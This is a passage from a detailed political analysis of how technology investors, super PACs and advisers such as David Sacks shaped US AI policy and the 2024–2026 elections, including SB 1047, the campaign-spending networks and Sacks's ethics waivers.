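On 5 July 2024 Andreessen and Ben Horowitz published "The Little Tech Agenda". "Little Tech" is their name for start-ups, as opposed to giants such as Google. They argued that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to start-ups and promised to support politicians of either party who would change it. Horowitz had announced this principle in 2023. Fortune (2024) quotes him as wanting candidates who supported an "optimistic, technology-enabled future".

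Eleven days later the two men endorsed Trump on their podcast. They gave their own money, not the firm's. In October Horowitz told his staff that he would also donate to groups supporting his old friend Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent.

Their complaints about Biden covered cryptocurrency as well as AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, was suing crypto companies, including the exchange Coinbase, an early a16z investment. In the podcast, as quoted by Techdirt, Horowitz called a16z the largest crypto investor in the world and said he had asked at least six times to meet the regulator's chair, Gary Gensler, without success.

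They also disliked Biden's policy on mergers. Far more start-ups are bought by larger companies than go public, so investors find it harder to turn their stakes into cash when antitrust regulators challenge acquisitions.

Andreessen described a tax proposal from Biden as the final straw. Households worth more than $100 million would have paid at least 25% of their income in tax, and any rise in the value of assets they had not sold would have counted as income. A founder whose shares rose by $200 million in a funding round could owe $50 million, even if she had no way to sell them. This would be a serious problem for start-ups, but the plan partly addressed it by letting people whose wealth was mostly in hard-to-sell assets defer the tax on those assets in return for an extra charge. The tax would also have applied to Andreessen and Horowitz.

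They objected to Biden's executive order on AI. About ten days before the podcast, they had a three-hour dinner with Trump at his golf club in New Jersey, where they discussed the Republican platform's promise to repeal the order. Techdirt, which is hostile to both men, writes that Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner. But the remarks it quotes show only that the two men "confirmed" his position with him, and Trump had promised to cancel the order as early as December 2023.

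Horowitz recalled Trump reasoning that AI was very scary, but that America had to win because otherwise China would. Andreessen had made the same argument about China in a June 2023 essay, as had the national security commission in 2021, so nobody at the dinner needed e/acc to reach it.

### The disputed meetings with Biden officials

After the election, Andreessen gave another reason for his choice. He said in podcast interviews that Biden officials had told him and Horowitz in May 2024 that the government would control AI through two or three large companies, and that they should not bother funding AI start-ups. When he objected that the mathematics was already widely known, he said, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do so again. Former Biden officials have disputed this account.

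In July 2024, two months after the meetings, Horowitz gave a milder version. He complained that people in the White House thought they knew that start-ups would not matter and that only a few companies would be able to build big models. That is a forecast about cost, which an official could believe without planning to forbid anyone from competing.

Public policy at the time fits the milder version better. Biden's order directed agencies to promote competition in AI. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised against restricting open models and recommended monitoring them for dangers instead. Officials may have spoken more bluntly in private, and both sides have reason to remember the conversation in their own favour. But if officials had announced a state-controlled cartel in May, it is odd that Horowitz described their position in July as a mistaken opinion about start-ups.

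### California's SB 1047

While Andreessen and Horowitz were choosing a president, they were also fighting a bill in California. Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 as the full version of the proposal he had published the previous September. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. In its final form, the bill required developers of such models to

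- publish a safety plan and keep the ability to shut the model down;
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a weapon that the model had helped to build, or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage;
- hire outside auditors every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a first violation caused serious harm, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so up to $10 million if that cost was $100 million.

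a16z and Y Combinator led the investors' opposition. Both had leaders, Andreessen and Garry Tan, who had put "e/acc" in their profiles, so this is one of the clearer cases of people with the label trying to stop a particular law. But they had plenty of company. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, and so did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and the Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, supported it. So did Elon Musk, who was campaigning for Trump at the time. Anthropic gave an amended version tentative support in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

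Opponents said the bill would hurt start-ups. Few start-ups could spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill exempted nearly all of them, and the serious argument was about indirect harm. Many start-ups build their products on open models from companies such as Meta. If Meta could be liable for what strangers did with its models, it might stop releasing them, and the start-ups would lose the models they build on. Supporters could answer that a company that took reasonable care would have little to fear, but nobody knew how a court would interpret "reasonable care" for a model that anyone can modify.

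Some opponents also warned that developers could go to prison. An early version of the bill would have required companies to certify their safety statements under penalty of perjury. That clause would have punished people for deliberately lying, not for failing to foresee a disaster. Legislators removed it in August 2024, along with a planned new regulator.

The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Rogelberg reports that Newsom thought the bill too broad and feared it would stifle innovation. In his veto message, Newsom also objected, as the investors had not, that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

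The investors wanted the veto, but that is weak evidence that they caused it. Newsom had other reasons to be careful with an industry that pays a large share of California's taxes, and powerful members of his own party had urged him to veto the bill. He did not rule out regulation, and a year later he signed a lighter bill by Wiener that required AI companies to publish their safety plans. Anthropic endorsed that bill too.

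### Leading the Future and the crypto model

In August 2025 the investors moved from lobbying against bills to spending on legislators' elections. They launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million in backing, mostly from a16z and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and would take the same position on regulation as David Sacks.

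Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Leading the Future's stated mission, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), is to fight policies that hold back innovation, delay AI's benefits or help China take the lead in AI, and to fight the people who support those policies. It wants national rules to replace state ones.

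The founders of Leading the Future modeled it on Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that a16z had also funded. According to The Argument, a politics magazine, Fairshake ran advertisements against politicians who opposed cryptocurrency. In 2024 it spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California. Both lost, which gave other politicians good reason to be wary of opposing the industry.

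Leading the Future's own figures are much higher than those in its filings. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported that the super PACs and their allied non-profits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found $50.8 million in the filings. Most of the other $74 million presumably went to the non-profits, which need not name their donors. One of them, Build American AI, does what Citation Needed calls "grassroots" organising against stricter AI rules.

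By the end of March 2026, the main committee had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each, which together made up 99% of the total on record. Leading the Future also named Joe Lonsdale, who had praised e/acc on his podcast, among its main donors in 2025, according to NOTUS.

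In March 2026, Trump's allies set up a separate group, the Innovation Council, which Sacks endorsed. It was led by a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House and planned to spend $100 million promoting the administration's AI policies (Bloomberg Government, *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda*, 2026). Like Leading the Future, it wanted a single national framework that would override state laws (Stan, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, 2026). The $100 million figure did not come from a filing, and by November all the AI super PACs in the country had together spent less than that on congressional races.

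### Public First and the other side's money

Supporters of AI regulation built a rival network, Public First, a few months after Leading the Future appeared. It has a non-profit called Public First Action and three super PACs, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February 2026, and by the end of June the group said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

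Some of Public First's donors are hidden too. Its Democratic super PAC received nearly $10 million from the non-profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to filings reported in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The filings list the non-profit but not its donors. The donors who are named include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million to the super PAC that works with both parties. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million.

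Anthropic has barred Public First from spending the company's money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge's (2026) analysis for The Intercept. This restriction matters less than it seems, because a group with $20 million for educating the public and another $20 million for anything it likes can use the first sum for education and spend all of the second on campaigns.

Like a16z, Anthropic has business reasons to donate, in addition to any reasons of conscience. It competes with OpenAI for staff, customers and investors, and Molly White told Michigan Public that the fight between the super PACs "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the companies.

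Smaller groups joined in:

- Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers founded with money from technology workers, campaigns for AI regulation and workers' rights.
- You Can Push Back belongs to Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who favours AI regulation.
- Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group that mostly helped Republican candidates for the Senate.
- Meta funded its own super PACs for state politics in Texas and California.

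Larsen's case shows that the source of a donor's fortune is a poor guide to which side he is on. Totals that combine AI and crypto groups are also misleading. a16z and its founders gave more than $115 million to federal politics, according to a New York Times count cited by Latin Times, but only about $50 million of that went to Leading the Future. Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*, reports that the two industries mostly lost there in March. Crypto groups supplied at least $12.8 million of the nearly $20 million, and spent it against two candidates who won anyway.

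### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a 35-year-old member of the New York State Assembly, became Leading the Future's main target. He had worked for Palantir and co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress.

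Leading the Future attacked early, claiming in one advertisement that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". By mid-February 2026 it had spent $1.1 million against Bores, and Public First had responded by spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

Estimates of the final spending differ because they include different groups. Sledge puts the two main networks' spending at $21.3 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg counts $19 million for Bores from all the groups that favour AI safety and $8 million against him. In both Stan's and Rogelberg's counts, about two-thirds or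 more of the money supported Bores.

Bores came second on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who won with 39% of the vote. But Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a pause in building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat one supporter of AI regulation, but the winner, Lasher, also supports it. The spending may not have caused the defeat, since Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

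The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an obvious interest in this interpretation, and Public First's millions must explain some of the rise. But reporters would have paid far less attention to a state legislator in a crowded race if billionaires had not been trying to defeat him.

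Neither network claimed victory. Josh Vlasto, a co-founder of Leading the Future, said only that it would continue to support candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Brad Carson, the architect of Public First, told The Information that the result was a "tactical defeat". The same day in Utah, Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate after attacking AI super PACs by name. He had earlier resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill.

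### The November 2026 results

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle, according to figures Stan takes from White's tracker. Most of it went to primaries. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending by the two main networks, 42% of it on the Bores race. He also found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

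Sledge published that figure five days before the vote, so late spending may have changed it. It also understates how much of the money could have affected who won, since the primary in a safe district decides who goes to Congress. Still, the share is small for groups that wanted to shape the next Congress.

The researchers and campaigners whom Sledge interviewed think the super PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Curi (2026) found in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that both networks' advertisements largely avoided mentioning AI, which supports this explanation. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent, so it was not short of cash.

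White's *Election results* page counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning to one side. Sixteen general-election races with AI or crypto money met that standard. On the morning after the vote, White could report the outcomes of 12 in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). AI groups had spent money in nine of those 12.

| Race | AI money only | Outcome |
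|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | She lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (Republican) | He lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 from the same group for Susan Collins (Republican) | She lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 from the same group for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | She lost |
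| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | He lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican), in his primary | He lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in her primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her | She lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican); $977,000 from You Can Push Back for Manny Rutinel (Democrat), in his primary | Rutinel won |
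| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican), in his primary | He won |

Leading the Future spent about $4.6 million on the two candidates it supported in these races, Graham and Buckhout, and both lost. Public First and its allies won in Colorado, Nebraska and North Carolina and lost in Alabama. The table excludes the Ohio Senate race because the money spent there was crypto money. That race was the technology industry's most expensive defeat of the night, with Sherrod Brown winning his way back to the Senate despite $64 million of spending against him.

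Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election. Graham had taken over her late brother's seat in July and said in a debate that America needed to build data centres. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. A late October poll had them tied at 48%, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). The money was also used against Graham in an advertisement that described data centres as "bankrolling her campaign".

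Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on candidates who were certain or very likely to win. Of the 68 seats where AI groups spent money, no more than 13 were competitive in November.

Backing candidates who are certain to win makes a super PAC look powerful. If it supports 90 such candidates and 10 in close races, it can advertise a 92% success rate even if eight of the ten lose. Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, claimed a similar record, telling an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

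The AI super PACs judged their results by different standards. Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but did not dwell on the fact that most of the Republicans it had supported in the closest races also lost. Leading the Future had told Axios in July that it aimed to build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that measure, winning a safe seat counts as a success because its holder will be voting on AI bills for years. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI with Brockman, one of Leading the Future's donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

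Neither reading allows enough for the national swing toward Democrats, who won control of Congress. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes Republican losses to the Iran war and rising costs. Every losing candidate in the table was a Republican, and most would have been at risk of losing even if they had received no AI money. A fair test would compare them with Republicans in similar seats who received none, but with nine races, even that could detect only a very large effect.

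### What donations can and cannot show about influence

Donations are good evidence of what donors care about. Andreessen and Horowitz spent $50 million on Leading the Future to influence AI rules, and they also spent heavily to influence crypto rules, which have little to do with e/acc.

Donations are weaker evidence that the donors changed a politician's mind, because people usually give to politicians who already agree with them. Trump had promised to cancel Biden's AI order seven months before the endorsement. The close races don't show that money wins elections either, and judging from safe seats, money often goes to the likely winner.

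Money does seem to help with access. Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics, told Michigan Public that such spending "helps shape who is at the table" when Congress writes a law. Trump's dinner with his new supporters is an example. But access does not guarantee influence. Before they endorsed anyone, Andreessen and Horowitz had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, and got nothing they wanted.

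Companies spend money on lobbying as well as elections. In 2025 OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company together spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress, about as much as the two super PAC networks spent on the 2026 primaries. Lobbyists can raise the details of a bill directly with the people drafting it, so their work may matter more for AI policy than who wins a House seat.

The super PACs can also influence politicians through fear. Kovacevich and White both think the groups care less about any one race than about the message it sends to other politicians. Suppose a legislator believes that sponsoring an AI safety bill brings a 5% chance of an attack, and that an attack would lower her chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. On average, sponsoring the bill would lower her chance by one percentage point, which may be enough to deter her if her voters are not thinking about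 AI. The super PAC spends nothing unless it attacks, so it can have more influence than its spending suggests.

The threat depends on politicians believing that attacks work, and they had reasons to doubt it in 2026. Bores lost but became nationally known. Rutinel, who had sponsored Colorado's pioneering AI law, won a seat in Congress. So did Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, who wants a federal agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence. New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act but signed it in December 2025, four months after Leading the Future launched.

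These politicians were not frightened off, but those who were are much harder to count, because FEC filings don't show when a legislator decides against introducing a bill. A researcher could look for them by comparing how many AI bills legislators sponsored before and after August 2025, in states where the super PACs were active and states where they were not.

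## How investors became government advisers

Within weeks of the November 2024 election, some investors who had backed Trump were helping to choose his officials. Job interviews, unlike donations, leave no public record, so accounts of the transition rely heavily on people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### Who advised on appointments

Elon Musk, whom Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) identified as the election's biggest donor, was the most prominent of the investors who became advisers. *The Silicon Valley billionaires steering Trump's transition*, a New York Times article by Schleifer, Haberman and Swan, describes a meeting at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, the week after the election. Trump brought Musk and Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, told his advisers that these were the two richest people in the world, and asked the advisers what they had brought.

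About a dozen of Musk's allies took breaks from their businesses to help with the transition. Many sat in on interviews as representatives of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Musk's cost-cutting project, but they dealt with much more than efficiency. Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office and had no experience in foreign affairs, interviewed candidates for the State Department and advised on AI policy. The investor Shaun Maguire, a member of the Chatham House chat group, interviewed candidates for senior defence jobs. Mark Pincus, who also took part in interviews, had mentioned effective accelerationism when commenting on Trump's victory, and his involvement is one of the few links between the movement's name and the transition.

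Andreessen had no formal role, according to a Financial Times report that Fortune (2024) summarised. He called himself an unpaid volunteer for DOGE and said he was spending about half his time helping Trump (Pringle, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says half of his time goes to helping Trump*). He interviewed candidates for senior posts at the State Department, the Pentagon and the Department of Health and Human Services. A person who spoke regularly to Trump told The Washington Post that Andreessen had also advised on candidates for the intelligence agencies.

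There is strong evidence that Andreessen took part, since several newspapers reported it and he talked about it on podcasts, but much weaker evidence that he decided who got a job. Schleifer and colleagues write that candidates typically had interviews with at least three teams at the transition headquarters, and that interviewers scored them on qualities such as competence and agreement with Trump's vision. Two of Andreessen's colleagues, Scott Kupor and Sriram Krishnan, got posts, but no published account shows who made the final choice.

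The Washington Post found that at least ten of Trump's choices for key posts had professional ties to Andreessen, Musk or Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir. One anonymous source familiar with the plans said they would be spread across the government and "have their marching orders", but the quoted remark does not specify the orders. Ten is a small number compared with the roughly 4,000 posts an incoming president fills, but it gave investors people they knew at several agencies.

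Beyond AI, Andreessen was pushing for looser cryptocurrency rules, less antitrust enforcement and changes in how the Pentagon buys equipment, according to people in touch with him. He and his peers also pressed Trump to keep his promise to revoke Biden's AI order.

### How Sacks became AI czar

David Sacks had known some of the most powerful people in this circle for decades. He met Thiel when he was a student at Stanford and later joined him and Musk at PayPal. He then founded Yammer, a business communications company that Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion, and in 2017 he started the venture capital firm Craft Ventures.

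He had also given and raised money for Republicans. The New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) found that he gave $1 million in 2022 to a super PAC supporting JD Vance's Senate campaign. In June 2024 he hosted a dinner at his San Francisco mansion that raised $12 million for Trump, who spoke on the "All-In" podcast two weeks later.

After the election, Trump's team asked Sacks to join the administration, and he agreed on the condition that he could keep working at Craft. Trump announced the appointment on 5 December. He said Sacks would "guide policy" on AI and cryptocurrency and lead the science council, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024).

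In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, later cited press reports that the transition team had created the job for Sacks and then scaled it back. She wrote that he reportedly did not want to sell his interest in Craft or take a full-time post that needed Senate confirmation. Sacks himself said on X that he had wanted to spend half his time in Washington guiding policy and half in Silicon Valley "staying on the cutting edge".

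Sacks described his plans on 20 December at a lunch for technology investors at Mar-a-Lago. A person familiar with his remarks told The Washington Post that he called Biden's AI order a document by Democratic insiders for Democratic insiders, and said it would have required "woke" AI. He promised a sensible process for working out what AI needed from government, which he did not think was very much.

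Sacks reached the same conclusion as e/acc for different reasons. His complaint about "woke" AI is closer to Andreessen's fear that a small elite would censor AI than to anything the e/acc founders wrote about physics.

### The advisers and their attachment to e/acc

The table lists nine of the best-known officials and advisers. "Shares policy aims" means the person favours fast AI development with few rules but has no known closer tie to e/acc.

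| Name | Post | Dates | Firm or institution | Attachment to e/acc | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | AI and crypto czar, then co-chair of the science council | Czar from January 2025 to March 2026 | Craft Ventures | Shares policy aims | His work against AI rules |
| Sriram Krishnan | White House senior policy adviser on AI | Chosen December 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz | Shares policy aims | His work for Sacks's agenda; long friendship with Andreessen |
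| Michael Kratsios | Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, co-chair of the science council | Director since March 2025 | Scale AI, earlier Thiel Capital | Shares policy aims | His work on technology policy in Trump's first term, before e/acc existed |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Chosen December 2024, in office from July 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | None shown | His only known link is his former firm |
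| Jim O'Neill | Deputy secretary of health | From June 2025 | Thiel Foundation and Mithril Capital | Interest, perhaps the label | The New Atlantis named him among figures whose attention e/acc had caught |
| Dean Ball | Adviser on AI at the Office of Science and Technology Policy | April to August 2025 | Mercatus Center, a research centre | Shares some policy aims | His opposition to California's SB 1047 |
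| Marc Andreessen | Member of the science council | Since March 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz | Used the label | Twitter profile by September 2023, manifesto that October |
| David Friedberg | Member of the science council | Since March 2026 | The Production Board | Shares policy aims | His comments on "All-In" |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Member of the science council | Since March 2026 | Meta | Shares some policy aims | His company's opposition to SB 1047 |

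None of the nine is known to have used the e/acc label while in government. Andreessen used it more than two years before he joined the council. O'Neill may once have used it too, but his government work was on health. Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios, who dealt with AI policy every day, have no known connection to the label.

Personal ties are a better guide to who got a post. Kupor was the first person Andreessen and Horowitz hired when they set up their firm in 2009 (Fortune, 2025), and Krishnan had been a partner there. Andreessen has sat on the board of Zuckerberg's company since 2008. Kratsios was once chief of staff at Thiel Capital (Fortune, 2024), O'Neill had helped run Thiel's foundation, and Friedberg hosts a podcast with Sacks. Only Ball, who had become known for writing about AI policy, has no obvious tie of this kind.

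But leading technology investors nearly all know one another, so many people Trump did not appoint would have had similar connections. The ties show which circle he recruited from, but not why he chose these members of it. A shared belief in e/acc is not needed to explain either the circle or the choice.

Kupor's appointment was only loosely related to AI. His agency manages the federal workforce and has no authority over AI companies. He had also interviewed for a job overseeing the General Services Administration, which manages government buildings and purchasing. Fortune reported that he resigned from the boards of some of his firm's funds before taking office, and that colleagues would take over his board seats. Unlike Sacks, he was a full-time official and could not keep his old job.

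### How Sacks kept his firm and most of his investments

American law makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to take part in government matters that affect their own finances, unless they qualify for an exception. Sacks could work for the government and for Craft at the same time because of three steps:

1. He served as an unpaid special government employee, a temporary status that allowed Craft to go on paying him.
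2. He and Craft sold, or began to sell, the investments that raised the most obvious conflicts.
3. The White House gave him waivers for much of what he kept.

The limit of 130 days a year for such employees averages two and a half days a week, or half a normal working week, which matches the division of time Sacks had announced.

In September 2025 Warren and seven other members of Congress questioned whether Sacks was keeping to the limit. They noted in a letter (Senator Warren's office, 2025) that under official guidance a day counts if the employee does more than trivial work on it. A few hours of calls from California could therefore use up a day. If Sacks had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on 25 July. The White House said that it counted only the days he worked as czar, but the total was not public.

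The White House counsel, David Warrington, granted the first waiver on 5 March 2025. The Lever quotes it as covering matters "of general applicability" to the digital asset industry, such as regulations that affect the whole industry rather than a contract or lawsuit involving one company. A second waiver covered AI, and the White House did not post it online until June, Axios (2025) reported.

The legal test is whether a financial interest is so large that it is likely to affect the integrity of the person's work. Warrington judged that Sacks's remaining crypto investments passed this test because they made up less than 3.8% of his total investment assets. For someone with $1 billion in investment assets, that could still be as much as $38 million.

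The law also requires the White House to consult the Office of Government Ethics before granting a waiver, though the White House makes the final decision. Trump had fired the office's director a month before the first waiver. Warren asked whether the office had supported that waiver. Sacks later said the office had approved his waivers.

| Industry | Sold, or in the process of selling by mid-2025 | Kept |
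|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | More than $200 million of assets, including Bitcoin, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks himself | Stakes in 20 companies, directly or through Craft |
| AI | Stakes in large companies including Meta, Amazon and Musk's xAI | Stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI, directly or through Craft |

### The press investigations and Sacks's reply

The New York Times reported on 30 November 2025 that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, according to his filings. Of these, 449 were related to AI. The White House classed 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although those companies advertised AI products or services. It classed Palantir, for example, as a software company. Forty-one of the companies had "AI" in their names.

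The White House said that Sacks had sold, or started to sell, more than 99% of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict of interest. Both sides' figures can be correct if the White House did not regard most of the 438 investments as possible conflicts. In one waiver, it said that many of the software companies did not use AI significantly in their main business, but conceded that many were likely to do so in future. The count also does not measure how much money was involved. Sacks's filings do not give the value of his remaining investments, and 449 small stakes could be worth less than one large stake he sold.

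The investigation also reported that Sacks had become close to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and had argued inside the White House for letting American companies sell more AI chips abroad. Analysts estimated that a deal with the United Arab Emirates could bring Nvidia as much as $200 billion. Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, replied that he had talked to many people besides Huang and that none of his holdings had benefited from the deal.

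His podcast gained from his new prominence too. Ticket sales for its annual conference rose from about $15 million to $21 million in a year. Hoffman said that Sacks had given up podcast income related to AI and crypto, such as sponsorship, but could still share in revenue from tickets and the $1,200 "All-In" tequila.

Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called David Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance.

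Sacks rejected the whole story. The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks* quotes his claim that he had debunked the reporters' accusations "in detail". He also hired a defamation law firm to write to the newspaper. On "All-In" he said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. Dozens of his friends in the technology industry defended him on X. The newspaper said it remained confident in its reporting.

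Sacks may be right that he lost money, because someone who sells shares in a fast-growing AI company can miss gains far larger than anything he could earn from a change in policy. But an official can have a conflict of interest without making a profit, because the law also covers interests that might affect his judgement. The investigation showed that a large part of Sacks's portfolio would benefit if AI companies grew quickly, which gave him a reason to favour light regulation independent of e/acc. It did not show that he chose any policy for the sake of a particular investment.

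### From czar to co-chair of the science council

Sacks announced on 26 March 2026 that he was stepping down as czar. He said in a television interview that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, Reuters reported. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, added that he had not served his 130 days consecutively. If he worked exactly 130 days in the 14 months between the inauguration and his announcement, he averaged about two days a week. He could lawfully have worked more, because the limit applies to any period of 365 days, not the whole appointment.

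He stayed on as co-chair of the science council with Kratsios, and said that he would now be able to make recommendations on technology beyond AI. The White House had named the council's first thirteen members the day before. They fall into five groups:

- Huang and Lisa Su of AMD run companies that design AI chips.
- Zuckerberg, Sergey Brin of Google, Michael Dell of Dell, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle made their names at large computing and internet companies.
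- Andreessen, Friedberg and Fred Ehrsam, a co-founder of the crypto exchange Coinbase, are investors.
- Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear energy companies, one working on fission and the other on fusion.
- John Martinis is a physicist who works on quantum computers.

Seven of the thirteen, those in the first two groups, come from companies that build AI or sell the equipment and computing power it needs. The nuclear executives could also gain from AI, since data centres use a lot of electricity. Andreessen's presence is therefore weak evidence that Trump was looking for e/acc supporters, because a president who only wanted advice from leading technology businesses might have chosen much the same list.

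Sacks's new position has an odd legal basis. The order that created the council, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, makes the president's science adviser and his "Special Advisor for AI & Crypto" co-chairs. Sacks stayed on as co-chair although he had given up that adviser job, known as czar. This may matter little in practice, because a president can change or reinterpret his own order. The order also ends the council in January 2027 unless Trump extends it.

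Six months after Sacks left the White House, Basu described him as a powerful outside adviser who still had direct access to the president and was shaping AI policy. Friedberg was also on the council, so two of the four "All-In" hosts now had formal advisory roles. Insiders mentioned a third, Chamath Palihapitiya, among the possible successors to Sacks as czar.

### The choice of Jay Clayton

In September 2026, Trump said he would appoint a new AI czar. *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems* (Gold, 2026) described this as an attempt to repair the AI industry's image. On 4 October, Trump gave the job to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, rather than Palihapitiya. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reported that Clayton would lead a new body called the Super Intelligence Force, which would coordinate the government's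 dealings with AI.

Clayton is a lawyer, not a technology investor. He spent most of his career at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, in Trump's first term. The commission sued the crypto company Ripple in December 2020, near the end of his time as chair. He later chaired the board of Apollo, a large investment firm, and served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He has no known connection to e/acc or to the investors' chat groups.

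Clayton's legal position also differs from Sacks's. The director of national intelligence is a full-time official whom the Senate must confirm, and he cannot split his time between the government and a venture capital firm. Before the appointment, officials discussed letting Clayton keep the intelligence post, according to CBS News' *Trump likely to pick Jay Clayton for AI czar, sources say*.

Clayton's appointment did not necessarily mean a change of policy. Trump said that under Clayton the United States would "continue to lead the world" in AI (AFP, *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar*, 2026). But he also said that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). That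 is a much wider range of people than sits on the science council.

### Officials and allies with other priorities

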